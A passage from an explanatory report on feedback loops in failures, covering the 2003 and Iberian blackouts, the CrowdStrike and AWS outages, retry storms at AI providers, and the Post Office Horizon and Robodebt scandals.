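| 12:33:21 | The last alternating-current lines to France disconnect | Not separately counted |
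| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France stops, and the grid collapses | All remaining generation |

Each of the three blocks was larger than the one before, as one would expect with a loop gain above 1. But these figures do not measure the gain, because the voltage was also rising for other reasons and nobody knows how much of each loss the previous one caused. The time between blocks shrank from 19 seconds to about one, so even an alert operator with working alarms could have done little.

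Automatic systems in both countries cut off customers, as they are supposed to when frequency falls. Reducing demand would have relieved the overloaded lines in Ohio, but it could not fix the high voltage in Spain. It may even have raised the voltage further, because disconnecting customers removed equipment that absorbs reactive power and left the lines with even less to carry. The defence plans worked as designed, but their designers had mainly prepared for a shortage of generation.

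Spain lost 25,638 MW of demand and Portugal 5,900 MW, according to Digital Substation. Their combined loss was more than 12 times the roughly 2,500 MW of generation that Spain had lost by 12:33:18. Some parts of Spain had no electricity for 16 hours.

### Protection that is safe for one plant

A power station has good reason to disconnect when the voltage is too high, because high voltage can destroy expensive equipment. If one plant disconnects, the effect on the grid is small. But neighbouring plants are exposed to much the same voltage, and if their settings are similar, they all disconnect at about the same time. As with the 100 leveraged funds, testing any one plant would not reveal the problem, because its protection would work and do almost no harm to the grid.

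Spain had left very little margin for high voltage. Most of Europe keeps its 400-kilovolt (kV) grid between 380 and 420 kV, but Spain allowed up to 435 kV at times. Its rules required generators to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. The grid could therefore be within its permitted range while some generators were already allowed to disconnect. Some plants were also set to disconnect at lower voltages than the rules allowed, or disconnected instantly when a short delay would have let a brief rise in voltage pass.

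According to ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025), the voltage on the grid side of the Granada transformer was only 417.9 kV when the transformer disconnected. Even the stricter European limit would have permitted that voltage. The voltage on the plants' side may have been higher, which is one reason operators cannot judge the risk of such a disconnection from grid-side readings.

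In 2003, the loop also involved generators that disconnected too early. Automatic systems cut more than 18,000 MW of demand in New York and Ontario to match the remaining generation. But many generators had settings that shut them down before these cuts could restore the balance, so more customers lost power. Some disconnected while the voltage was still at least 90% of normal, although the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force saw no reason for a setting above 80%.

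Equipment should sometimes disconnect. A generator that survives a blackout undamaged can help restart the grid, and disconnection can also keep a failure from spreading. In 2003, long lines in Pennsylvania shut down quickly and separated the failing area from the grid to the south and west, which stayed on. Most of New England also kept its power after it separated from New York, because it had roughly enough generation for its own demand. The effect of a disconnection depends on what remains on each side, and no plant owner can work that out alone.

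The parties in Spain disagreed about who was responsible. Red Eléctrica (2025), the national grid operator, said that some generators had disconnected incorrectly and that others had broken the rules on voltage control. Renewable energy associations replied, in a statement published by Strategic Energy, that the law had not allowed their plants to help control the voltage. Their equipment could probably have done so, since EPRI (2025), an American research institute, noted that Spain had required the capability for many years but had not used it. Spain changed the rule in June 2025.

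ENTSO-E's panel found no single cause, and the evidence supports that conclusion. Some conventional power stations absorbed less reactive power than they should have, but their obligations were loose and they faced no penalty for falling short. The evidence is weaker for the early speculation that Spain simply had too much renewable energy. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) rejects that explanation, along with the idea that the grid lacked *inertia*, the stabilising effect of heavy spinning generators. The panel's simulations showed that more inertia would not have kept Spain synchronised with the rest of the European grid, but that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

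### The theory of interdependent networks

In Ohio, a computer failure contributed to a power failure, and power failures can in turn shut down computers. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009; published in *Nature* in 2010) presents a mathematical model of two networks that depend on each other in this way. In the model, every power station needs one particular computer to control it, and every computer needs one particular power station. The links within each network are placed at random.

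The cascade begins when some power stations fail at random, and the computers that depend on them fail too. This breaks up the computer network, and any computer cut off from the largest connected group also stops working. The power stations that relied on those computers then fail, which breaks up the power network further, and the process repeats until no more stations or computers fail.

A single random network holds together as long as each node has, on average, more than one link to a surviving node, while the interdependent pair needs about 2.5. The table gives results from the paper's equations for very large networks with an average of four links per node.

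| Nodes that fail at the start | Still working in a single network | Still working in each of two interdependent networks |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | 0% |
| 70% | 9% | 0% |

As initial damage increases, a single network shrinks gradually, while the interdependent pair looks only moderately worse until one more percentage point of damage destroys it. The model also reverses a standard result about *hubs*, nodes with many links. Hubs make a single network more robust to random failures, but they offer less protection in an interdependent pair because a hub may rely on a poorly connected node in the other network. For the same average number of links, a network with large hubs also has more nodes with very few links, and these are easily cut off.

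Real grids differ from the model in important ways. When FirstEnergy's alarms failed, its power lines kept working, because they depended on the software only through the operators' decisions. New England kept its power after becoming isolated, whereas the model assumes that any isolated group stops working. The model also doesn't include electric current, so it cannot represent a rise in voltage or a line that fails because it has taken on another line's load.

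Later researchers relaxed some of these assumptions. *Cascading failures in interdependent networks with finite functional components* (2016) allows smaller groups to keep working after they separate, and *Cascading Failures in Interdependent Networks with Multiple Supply-Demand Links and Functionality Thresholds* (2017) lets each node have several suppliers. Earlier work that the 2017 paper cites found that the collapse becomes gradual if the two networks depend on each other weakly enough. Backup batteries and manual controls weaken this dependence. However, another study it cites found that interdependent networks are extremely vulnerable when their links are limited by distance, as a grid's are.

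The theory is therefore better at showing that a collapse can be sudden than at predicting whether a particular grid will collapse. It does not explain the Iberian cascade, which took place within the electricity network. Dependence between networks mattered more afterwards, when voice communications failed at local grid companies and power stations, which slowed the return of power.

### What grid operators simulate, and what they missed

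In 2003, FirstEnergy had software that could simulate the loss of its next line or generator, but its staff did not use it routinely or run it on the afternoon of the blackout. Many other operators had no such tool for live conditions. The reliability rules were voluntary, and the task force's main recommendation was to make them compulsory, which the United States did in 2007. North American operators must now assess the live state of their grids at least every 30 minutes, including what would happen after the next failure. Separate rules require that relays on important lines not respond to heavy overloads as if they were short circuits.

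These simulations detect the danger that arose in Ohio after the first line failed. Simulating an entire cascade is much harder. When the task force published its report, almost eight months after the blackout, its detailed model had reached only 4:10:40 p.m., before most of the generators shut down. One obstacle was missing evidence, since investigators had no useful information about the cause for 40% of the generators that went offline during or after the cascade.

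Red Eléctrica also ran simulations. On the morning of the Iberian blackout, it checked whether it needed to replace an unavailable power station in Andalusia for the rest of the day and concluded that it did not. Its daily calculations assumed that every generator would follow the rules on voltage. That is a reasonable thing to expect of generators, but a simulation of a feedback loop has to be based on their actual behaviour. The actual protection settings were different at many plants, and operators could neither see nor control most rooftop solar panels. pv magazine reports that they also had no live measure of the gap between the reactive power they needed and the amount generators were providing.

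The official thresholds for recording incidents would not have flagged the voltage either. *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026), a blog post that reproduces part of the panel's report, shows that Spain's voltage was more than 10% above its nominal level for 16 seconds. European rules count this as a voltage violation only after 30 seconds, and the grid had collapsed by then.

The panel recommended automatic control of shunt reactors, a stricter voltage limit for Spain, and defence plans that respond to rapid changes in voltage. It also asked operators to verify generators' protection settings and to investigate unexpected disconnections on ordinary days, when a plant that disconnects too early causes no blackout and is easy to overlook. These recommendations are voluntary. ENTSO-E also found that high voltage caused a blackout in North Macedonia, according to Balkan Green Energy News, so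 the risk extends beyond Spain.

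## The CrowdStrike outage of 2024 and the Amazon cloud outage of 2025

A blackout spreads from one piece of equipment to the next, but a software supplier can disable millions of machines directly by sending them all the same error. On 19 July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed what Microsoft estimated were about 8.5 million Windows computers, disrupting airlines, hospitals and banks worldwide. This was a common shock, and most of the damage did not come from feedback loops. In October 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud business repaired a fault in under three hours, but the outage continued for almost twelve more hours, partly because of feedback loops.

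### One update, 8.5 million crashes

CrowdStrike's Falcon program monitors computers for signs of an attack. It includes AI models, but the 2024 outage came from a separate set of detection rules that the company updates often. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), a type of rule introduced in February 2024 had 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20 values. In tests and the first few updates, the 21st field held a *wildcard*, which matches anything, so the program never looked for the missing value. On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out a rule that required a specific value in that field, and the program crashed when it tried to read the missing value. Because Falcon runs in the core of Windows, the whole computer crashed too.

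The update was live for only 78 minutes, from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC, as Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports. CrowdStrike had not released it in stages, but now sends each new rule to a small group of machines first and to larger groups only if nothing goes wrong. If 1% of the affected machines had received the faulty rule first, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

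In the CrowdStrike outage, crashed computers did not make other computers crash. Machines that had escaped the faulty update were at no further risk, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details on Today's Outage*, and those running Linux or macOS never used the file. Recovery was slow because many machines crashed again each time they restarted, and staff had to repair them by hand. By 29 July, about 99% of Falcon's Windows installations were back online. Slow repairs are enough to explain why a 78-minute fault took ten days to clear up, without a feedback loop. Repaired machines stayed repaired, so the remaining work shrank as staff fixed each one.

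### Why Delta recovered more slowly

Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and put the cost at about $500 million, while other large American airlines hit by the CrowdStrike update recovered within about three days. Delta said its crew-tracking software could not process the number of changes the shutdown created.

This problem can make itself worse. A cancelled flight leaves pilots and cabin crew in the wrong city, and each of them needs a new assignment. If the software falls behind, other flights are left without crews and the airline cancels those too, which gives the software even more changes to process. Southwest Airlines had a similar breakdown in December 2022, when it cancelled nearly 17,000 flights after a winter storm, so faulty security software is not the only possible trigger.

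The companies disagreed about who was to blame. Delta said that about 60% of its most important applications depended on Windows and CrowdStrike, so the update hit it unusually hard. CrowdStrike's lawyers asked why Delta's competitors had recovered faster, and said the airline had turned down on-site help. Delta replied that the offer from CrowdStrike's chief executive came after it had restored most of its critical systems. Microsoft's lawyers said Delta's crew-tracking system ran on technology from other suppliers, such as IBM, and that Delta had apparently failed to modernise its computers. Delta answered that it had invested billions of dollars in them.

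Delta, CrowdStrike and Microsoft were all preparing for a court case when they gave their accounts, and Delta sued CrowdStrike in October 2024. But the accounts are partly compatible, because the lawyers for CrowdStrike and Microsoft mostly described Delta's recovery, while Delta described the trigger. Estimating the loop gain would require knowing how many flights Delta cancelled because of broken computers and how many because of missing crews.

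### How Amazon's database lost its address

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power to other companies. Its data centres in northern Virginia run a database service called DynamoDB, which many customers use and AWS's own services depend on. Programs look up the database's address in a record, much as people look up a phone number by name.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes how this record became empty. A planning program regularly produces new lists of addresses, and three copies of a second program install them. The copies work independently so that one can fail without stopping the others. On the night of 19 October, one copy ran far behind. It had checked at the start that its list was newer than the one in use, but by the time it finished, another copy had just installed an even newer list, which the slow copy overwrote. The other copy,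 which was clearing out old lists, then deleted the one now in use, and the automatic system could not repair the damage.

From 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, programs could not find the database. Engineers identified the problem within an hour, but the failure had also disabled some of the internal tools they needed to fix it. They restored the record at 2:25 a.m.

### Twelve hours after the repair

By then, a second AWS system was also failing, the software that manages the physical servers on which customers' virtual machines run. This software holds a *lease* on each server, a temporary record that the server is under its control, and checks each server every few minutes to keep the lease active. The checks needed the database, so the leases gradually expired while it was unavailable. Virtual machines that were already running kept working, but AWS could not start new ones on a server without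 a lease.

When the database came back, the manager tried to renew a large number of leases at once. The attempts took so long that they timed out, and each timeout added a new attempt to the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse".

An invented example shows how a manager can get stuck. Suppose it can process 100 attempts to renew server leases a minute, and each attempt expires after five minutes. If 400 servers are waiting, it finishes in four minutes. If 2,000 are waiting, it renews the first 500 leases in time, and the other 1,500 attempts expire. New attempts for those servers then join the queue behind the expired ones. If the manager still works through the expired attempts, it needs another 15 minutes, and by then the new attempts have expired too, so it keeps working at full speed without renewing any more leases.

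Engineers had no established procedure for this. After trying several other measures, they limited incoming work and restarted parts of the manager, which emptied its queues.

| Pacific time | Hours since the start | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m. | 0 | The address record becomes empty |
| 2:25 a.m. | 2.6 | Engineers restore the record, and the server manager starts to renew leases |
| 4:14 a.m. | 4.4 | Engineers limit incoming work and begin restarting the manager |
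| 5:28 a.m. | 5.7 | All leases are back, but a backlog of network settings remains |
| 9:36 a.m. | 9.8 | Engineers switch off an automatic safeguard that is removing healthy capacity |
| 10:36 a.m. | 10.8 | Network settings reach new virtual machines at normal speed |
| 2:20 p.m. | 14.5 | The main outage ends |

The safeguard that engineers switched off at 9:36 had created another loop. AWS regularly checks the machines behind its load balancers, which spread requests across many machines, and removes any that fail. That morning, new machines were entering service before their network settings had arrived, so healthy machines failed one check, left service, passed the next and returned. This switching overloaded the checking system, and the resulting delays led AWS's automatic controls to remove even more capacity. As with the Spanish power stations, a rule that makes sense for one faulty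 unit did harm when many units appeared faulty together. AWS has since said it will limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove when checks fail.

About 82% of the outage's duration came after the repair, but loops did not necessarily cause 82% of the damage. The first 2.6 hours were probably worse for many customers, because they could not reach the database at all. Some of the later delay was also ordinary slow recovery, as in the CrowdStrike outage, while AWS worked through the backlog of network settings and cautiously lifted the limits it had imposed.

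### Metastable failures and retry storms

The collapse of the server manager was a *metastable failure*, a breakdown that continues after its trigger has gone because a feedback loop sustains it. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) introduced this framework for failures that engineers had known by many names, such as "death spirals" and "retry storms".

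A retry storm begins when programs repeat requests that have failed. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a service that can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 700. A background task temporarily cuts its capacity to 600. Requests start to fail, programs send them again, and the load doubles to 1,400. When the background task ends, capacity returns to 1,000, but the load stays at 1,400 because requests are still failing.

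This service was at risk before anything went wrong. If programs may send each request twice, the service is certain to recover only when fewer than 500 new requests arrive each second. More generally, with a capacity of C and up to r retries per request, the safe limit is C/(1 + r). Huang and colleagues call a system *vulnerable* if it handles its normal load but a large enough trigger could push it into lasting failure. Operators choose to run systems in this state because it is much cheaper. For example, a database that can answer 300 requests a second can support 3,000 if a *cache*, a store of recent answers, handles 90% of them. If the cache fails, the database receives ten times the load it can handle.

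A longer queue can prevent a server from recovering after a surge in requests. Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, simulated a server that can handle ten requests a second and normally receives five. The program sending them waits five seconds for an answer and retries up to five times. After a ten-minute surge, the server recovered if its queue could hold 35 requests but stayed stuck if the queue could hold 150. The server needs 3.5 seconds to clear a full queue of 35 but 15 seconds to clear one of 150, so with the longer queue the sender has given up on each request long before the server reaches it.

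Metastable failures are a small share of all incidents but a larger share of severe ones. Huang and colleagues found 21 in hundreds of public incident reports and added one from inside Twitter. The 22 cases came from 11 organisations and included at least 4 of the 15 major AWS outages in a decade. Retries sustained more than half of the published cases, and outages most often lasted four to ten hours. These counts are rough because companies report incidents in varying detail and the researchers sometimes had to judge whether a loop was present.

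In more than 55% of the published cases, engineers recovered by directly reducing the load, for example by rejecting requests. A limit on retries can do this automatically. If retries in the retry storm could add at most 10% to normal traffic, the load would peak at 770 instead of 1,400, and the service would recover as soon as its capacity returned.

### Outages at AI companies in 2025 and 2026

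AI companies run on similar systems and depend on outside suppliers. During the Amazon outage, users lost access to services including ChatGPT and the AI search service Perplexity, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hours-long AWS outage takes numerous services offline* (2025). OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes accounts of its own outages, and the table shows four of them.

| Date | Duration | Trigger | Response that made it worse |
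|---|---|---|---|
| 9–10 June 2025 | 15 hours 24 minutes | A routine update cut servers off from the network | None mentioned |
| 3 February 2026 | 2 hours 53 minutes | A faulty configuration change | Retries slowed recovery in one region |
| 20 April 2026 | About 1 hour 40 minutes | A temporary fault overloaded the login system | Retries, caching and routing added to the overload |
| 23 July 2026 | 6 hours 42 minutes | Network maintenance failed at a supplier | The supplier's protection against attacks caused a second wave |

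The longest outage, in June 2025, happened without a feedback loop. OpenAI reported that engineers had to restore many servers without a tool for quickly reconnecting them, and that about 35% of ChatGPT requests failed at the worst point.

The February outage is the clearest example of feedback. OpenAI (2026) says the configuration change had passed its internal tests. After it went live, logins failed and users' programs retried. The extra traffic slowed the system that distributes configuration settings, which was also needed to deliver the correction. Most regions recovered within 51 minutes, but the one with this "feedback loop" took about two hours longer. In April, the fault forced some users to log in again, which put more load on the system that was already failing. OpenAI plans to stop such errors from triggering unnecessary logins.

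The second wave in July began after service had returned at 11:16 a.m., when the supplier's automatic protection against traffic-flooding attacks disrupted it again, according to OpenAI. The protection may have flagged returning users as an attack, much as the bank's filter flagged honest customers' retries as fraud.

There is much less evidence about the institutions that rely on these models. OpenAI's accounts for June, February and April describe errors and recovery times but not what business customers did or lost. Public complaint counts are a poor substitute. ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* reports that the website Downdetector received 314,996 complaints about Anthropic's Claude in the first quarter of 2026. But a bank's customers would not complain about Claude unless they knew the bank used it. Complaints can also rise when businesses are unaffected. On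 2 March 2026, Claude's consumer apps failed, but businesses that had built Claude into their own systems were not affected, according to Carrier Management (2026).

### Would customers or agents spread an outage?

Customers who switch to a rival during an outage could overload it, as the load from a failed power line can overload the next. Suppose three AI companies of equal size each use 70% of their capacity. If one fails and all its customers move evenly to the other two, each of those needs 105% of its capacity. If only half the customers move, each needs 87.5%, which it can handle. Banks that share a few AI suppliers would be among the customers competing for the spare capacity.

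No public evidence clearly shows that this has happened. In June 2024, ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity failed on the same day. Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* attributes Perplexity's failure to a surge in requests. Some of those requests may have come from people who could not use ChatGPT, but the report does not establish this.

The three outages of 3 September 2026 are no better as evidence. ChatGPT, Claude and SpaceXAI's Grok failed at overlapping times, and some Grok services were down for about three and a half hours. According to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), OpenAI blamed a routing error that it fixed in about half an hour, Anthropic blamed an infrastructure problem, and SpaceXAI confirmed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis. None of these explanations involves customers arriving from a rival. The outages may have had a common cause,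 because SpaceXAI apologised to "compute partners" affected by the Memphis outage, but nobody has confirmed one.

Claude's outage in March suggests that many people can change provider quickly. Anthropic said it was facing "unprecedented demand", and Tom's Guide's *Claude crashes under 'unprecedented demand'* links the new users to a boycott of ChatGPT over OpenAI's work with the American military. But those users left ChatGPT by choice, so Claude's outage was not caused by an outage elsewhere.

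It is also unclear whether AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, have made outages worse by retrying failed requests. In its February account, OpenAI blamed retries by "clients", which could mean agents or ordinary apps, and did not say how many there were.

Agents could make retry storms much worse, because retries multiply when several layers of software each retry. If an agent tries a step up to three times, the software it uses to reach the model sends each attempt up to three times, and its company's network sends each of those up to three times, one step can produce 27 requests. A provider that can handle 1,000 requests a second could then be sure of recovering only if agents started fewer than about 37 new steps each second. But developers can program agents to wait longer after each failure, which is harder to get impatient users to do.

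After the February outage, OpenAI said it would add *circuit breakers*, software that stops requests from reaching a failing service. On 25 July 2026, users of ChatGPT, OpenAI's coding agent Codex and its business services received errors with a label ending in "circuit_open", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit by another outage as ChatGPT, Codex, and APIs stumble together* (2026). The label suggests that a circuit breaker was blocking their requests. Blocking requests can protect the failing service from a retry storm, but a bank that needs an answer from the model still has to manage without one.

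## The Post Office and Robodebt scandals

Amazon's engineers knew within an hour what had caused their outage and wanted to end it, but in two public-sector scandals, managers defended a faulty system despite years of warnings. The British Post Office trusted faulty accounting software called Horizon and prosecuted people who ran its branches over money that had never gone missing. The Australian government's Robodebt scheme calculated debts with simple arithmetic and demanded welfare repayments that people did not owe. Neither system was modern AI, but in both cases a public body treated a computer's output as proof against people who could not easily check it.

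### How convictions became proof that Horizon worked

The Post Office began installing Horizon, accounting software from Fujitsu, in 1999. Self-employed *subpostmasters* run most branches. They entered each transaction, and Horizon calculated how much cash and stock the branch should have. If the branch had less, the difference was a shortfall. Bugs in Horizon could create a shortfall when nothing was missing.

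The contract made subpostmasters liable for losses caused by their own carelessness or error, but the Post Office generally demanded repayment of any shortfall. Its helpline staff told many callers that nobody else had the problem. Some subpostmasters paid from their savings. Others signed accounts they knew were wrong so that they could open the next day, which exposed them to a charge of false accounting.

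In England and Wales, the Post Office investigated and prosecuted these cases itself, although it was also the supposed victim. It could drop a theft charge if the subpostmaster admitted false accounting. Jo Hamilton, who ran a branch in Hampshire, accepted such a deal over a shortfall of about £36,000, on condition that she repaid the money and did not blame Horizon. Her guilty plea then added to the apparent evidence that the software was reliable.

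The Post Office used its court victories to discourage other subpostmasters from blaming Horizon. In 2010 a jury convicted Seema Misra, a subpostmaster in Surrey, of stealing about £75,000, though she had argued that Horizon was at fault. She was eight weeks pregnant when the judge sent her to prison. A Post Office lawyer wrote to colleagues that he hoped the case would deter others from joining the "Horizon bashing bandwagon".

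Managers can become more confident in a system without any real evidence. Suppose a manager is 90% sure that Horizon is sound, which means odds of 9 to 1, and treats each conviction as weak evidence for this, multiplying the odds by 1.2. After ten convictions the odds are about 56 to 1 and the manager is 98% sure, rising to 99.7% after twenty. But if courts would convict on Horizon's figures whether or not the figures were right, a conviction is no evidence either way, so the multiplier should be 1 and the manager should still be 90% sure.

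That confidence completed the feedback loop, because a manager who is 99.7% sure of the software will dismiss the next subpostmaster's complaint and prosecute. Courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters between 1999 and 2015, an average of more than 50 a year. Anyone who trusted Horizon could take these convictions as a sign that it was catching thieves, though a sceptic would have asked whether so many subpostmasters could really be dishonest.

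### Why error reports stayed hidden

Each conviction also made it harder to admit a fault, because it added to the number of cases an admission would reopen, from a few in 2000 to hundreds ten years later.

In August 2010 a senior Post Office manager, Rod Ismay, wrote an internal report defending Horizon. He warned that the Post Office would have to disclose any independent review in court. If the Post Office seemed to doubt its own system, he wrote, it would have to stop prosecutions, and past convictions would come into question. Around the same time, Post Office and Fujitsu staff discussed a bug that had affected about 60 branches. Their notes listed the possible effect on legal cases as a risk of telling the branches. Misra's trial began weeks later, and her lawyers did not know about the bug.

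In 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, warned that its main expert witness, a Fujitsu engineer, had failed to tell courts about bugs he knew of. The Post Office then started a weekly call to collect reports of Horizon problems in one place. Within weeks, Clarke wrote again because he had heard of an instruction to shred the minutes of these calls.

Suppressing error reports creates a feedback loop of its own. If managers hide one report, the next person to complain appears to be alone and is easier to dismiss. The loop also removes the evidence needed to measure it. An outside assessor who counted Horizon's acknowledged faults in 2012 would have found few and might have concluded that the software was reliable.

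A lawsuit by 555 subpostmasters finally broke the loop. In December 2019 a High Court judge ruled that Horizon had contained bugs that could cause shortfalls, and compared the Post Office's denials to maintaining that the earth is flat. Appeal judges quashed 39 convictions in one ruling in April 2021, and Parliament passed a law quashing hundreds more in May 2024.

The benefits department also prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters with the Post Office's support. *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (Flinders, 2026) reports delays in reviewing those cases. The first appeal over Capture, an earlier system, has reached the Court of Appeal, and the Post Office is opposing it. *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* (Flinders, 2026) reports that an influential group has told the Post Office there is a clear case that the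 Capture convictions are unsafe.

### Convictions, deaths and compensation

The public inquiry, led by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, published its first volume in July 2025. The inquiry estimated that about 1,000 people across the United Kingdom were prosecuted and convicted, according to The Independent. Scottish Legal News' *At least 13 suicides linked to Post Office Horizon scandal* reports that at least 13 people are thought to have killed themselves as a result of the scandal, and at least 59 more considered suicide. These are minimum figures because the inquiry depended on survivors and families coming forward.

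The inquiry also estimated that as many as 10,000 people may have been affected, STV News' *Post Office Inquiry* reports. More than 13,300 claimants have already received compensation, totalling £1,666 million, according to the government's *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 July 2026* (2026).

| Scheme | Main group it covers | Paid by 31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon Shortfall Scheme | Subpostmasters with shortfalls who did not join the lawsuit | £1,026 million |
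| Shortfall scheme appeals | People who challenged their shortfall award | £17 million |
| Group Litigation Order scheme | The 555 who sued | £235 million |
| Horizon Convictions Redress Scheme | People whose convictions Parliament quashed | £319 million |
| Overturned Convictions scheme (closed) | People whose convictions the courts quashed | £68 million |

Running the schemes had cost another £126.1 million in legal fees by the end of June, excluding the claimants' own lawyers, according to *Post Office Horizon redress legal costs data as of 30 June 2026* (2026). Williams criticised the Post Office and its advisers for an "unnecessarily adversarial" attitude to compensation, which he said had lowered settlements. In June 2026 a committee of MPs asked ministers to clear the remaining shortfall claims by the end of the year and called on Fujitsu to make an interim payment immediately, according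 to Morning Star's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year*.

### The presumption that computers work correctly

Courts should have limited the harm, but English law made that difficult. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) describes a presumption that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. To rebut it, a defendant needs some evidence of a fault, which is usually in the records of the organisation bringing the case. That organisation can refuse to disclose them by arguing that nobody has shown a fault. Fujitsu kept a log of known Horizon errors, and the Post Office resisted disclosing it even in the 2019 litigation.

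Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on computer evidence to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the output, and that nobody had used it improperly. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended repealing the section. It thought the test was becoming impractical as computers grew more complex, and that most errors were either obvious or caused by people entering the wrong data. Parliament repealed section 69 in 1999, the year Horizon was introduced. Courts then applied to computers an older presumption that mechanical devices had been working properly.

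Lord Arbuthnot, who has campaigned for the subpostmasters since he was an MP, told the House of Lords that the repeal happened partly because the Post Office wanted to make prosecutions easier (Parallel Parliament, *All 2 Lord Beamish contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26*, 2026). The Law Commission had its own reasons, so the repeal might well have happened anyway.

Ministers from both main parties have defended the presumption, warning that making prosecutors prove the reliability of every phone record would delay trials, since almost every criminal case now involves some computer evidence. In February 2026, a group of peers proposed bringing section 69 back (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026), but their version was open to the same objection.

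The peers' second attempt, in March, largely met it. According to Parallel Parliament, the new clause would have abolished the presumption but let courts accept computer evidence that nobody challenged or could reasonably challenge. Prosecutors would have had to satisfy the court of a system's reliability only when there was a real dispute. Arbuthnot added that the minister, Baroness Levitt, had sent him examples of stricter rules abroad. German courts, for instance, require systems to meet formal test protocols. Arbuthnot pointed out that criminal justice in such countries had continued to function.

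The peers withdrew their clause on 10 March because they understood that Levitt preferred to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which a committee of judges and lawyers writes. There has been little visible progress since. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *20 March 2026 minutes* (2026) do not mention computer evidence, and its next set of changes, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), left the parts on hearsay and expert evidence unchanged. The government's call for evidence had closed in April 2025.

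The courts have since had their own software scandal. According to Solicitors Journal's *reimagining access to justice in a digital age*, it emerged in August 2025 that the courts service had covered up a bug that caused evidence to be lost or overwritten, or to appear lost.

### How Robodebt created false debts

Australia's welfare agency, Centrelink, pays benefits every two weeks, and the amount depends on what the person earned in that fortnight. The tax office holds income figures for the whole year. Starting in 2015, Robodebt compared the tax office's figures with the earnings in Centrelink's records. If they did not match and the recipient did not supply better information, the system divided the annual income by 26 and assumed that the person had earned that amount every fortnight.

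In an invented example, a benefit pays $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. A woman works for half the year, earning $1,600 a fortnight and claiming nothing. She then loses her job and correctly receives $500 for each of the other 13 fortnights. The system averages her annual income of $20,800 over the whole year, which gives $800 a fortnight. At that income, she would have been entitled to only $150. The system therefore calculates that Centrelink overpaid her by $350 in each of the 13 fortnights and issues her a debt of $4,550, although she owes nothing.

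Averaging is accurate for someone who earns a steady wage all year, but not for people with irregular work, who are the most likely to need benefits for part of a year.

Centrelink staff had used averaging before Robodebt, but they had often asked employers for payslips when the figures did not match. Robodebt removed most of that work and left recipients to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from several years earlier. Some letters went to old addresses, and the system treated people who did not reply much like those who could not find their payslips. By late 2016 Centrelink was starting about 20,000 reviews a week, roughly as many as it had once done in a year.

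Robodebt was less of a loop than Horizon. One false debt did not directly cause another, and much of the harm came from applying the same wrong rule to hundreds of thousands of people, which is closer to a common shock. The feedback came through the budget. The government counted the debts as savings and included further savings from the scheme in later budgets, so each expansion made the scheme more costly to stop.

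### Why legal advice and tribunal rulings did not stop it

The government appointed a Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes. Its July 2023 report called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" and showed the many chances officials had to stop the scheme.

| Date | Warning | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
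| Late 2014 | Government lawyers advise that averaging does not fit the law | The proposal that goes to Cabinet says no new law is needed |
| Early 2017 | The Ombudsman investigates complaints | Officials mislead the Ombudsman's office about the legal advice |
| March 2017 | A tribunal member, Terry Carney, rules that averaging alone cannot prove a debt | The department neither appeals nor changes the scheme |
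| August 2018 | An outside law firm's draft advice finds averaging unlawful | The department never asks for a final version |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, reaches the same view | The government stops relying on averaging in November |

The tribunal rulings did not stop the scheme because each applied to only one person. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other recipients and their lawyers could not find them. The department did not appeal the cases it lost, which allowed it to continue the scheme. An appeal would have taken the question to a higher level, where a ruling would have been public and harder to ignore.

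Something similar happened when recipients went to the Federal Court. After Madeleine Masterton sued in 2019, the department recalculated her debt as zero, which left her with little to sue over. It also recalculated Deanna Amato's debt as zero, but it had already taken her tax refund, so her lawyers could still claim interest on the money. In November 2019 the government conceded in her case that the debt had no legal basis.

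The Ombudsman's report also did harm, because the government cited it in support of the scheme even though it had recommended improvements without ruling on whether averaging was lawful. As with the Horizon convictions, a check made without the key evidence was later treated as proof.

Officials and ministers also discouraged complaints. In early 2017, after recipients criticised the scheme in the press, the office of the responsible minister, Alan Tudge, gave journalists details of complainants' welfare histories. The commission called his use of such information an abuse of power. It also examined the suicides of two young men who had been pursued for debts, and was confident that there had been other such deaths.

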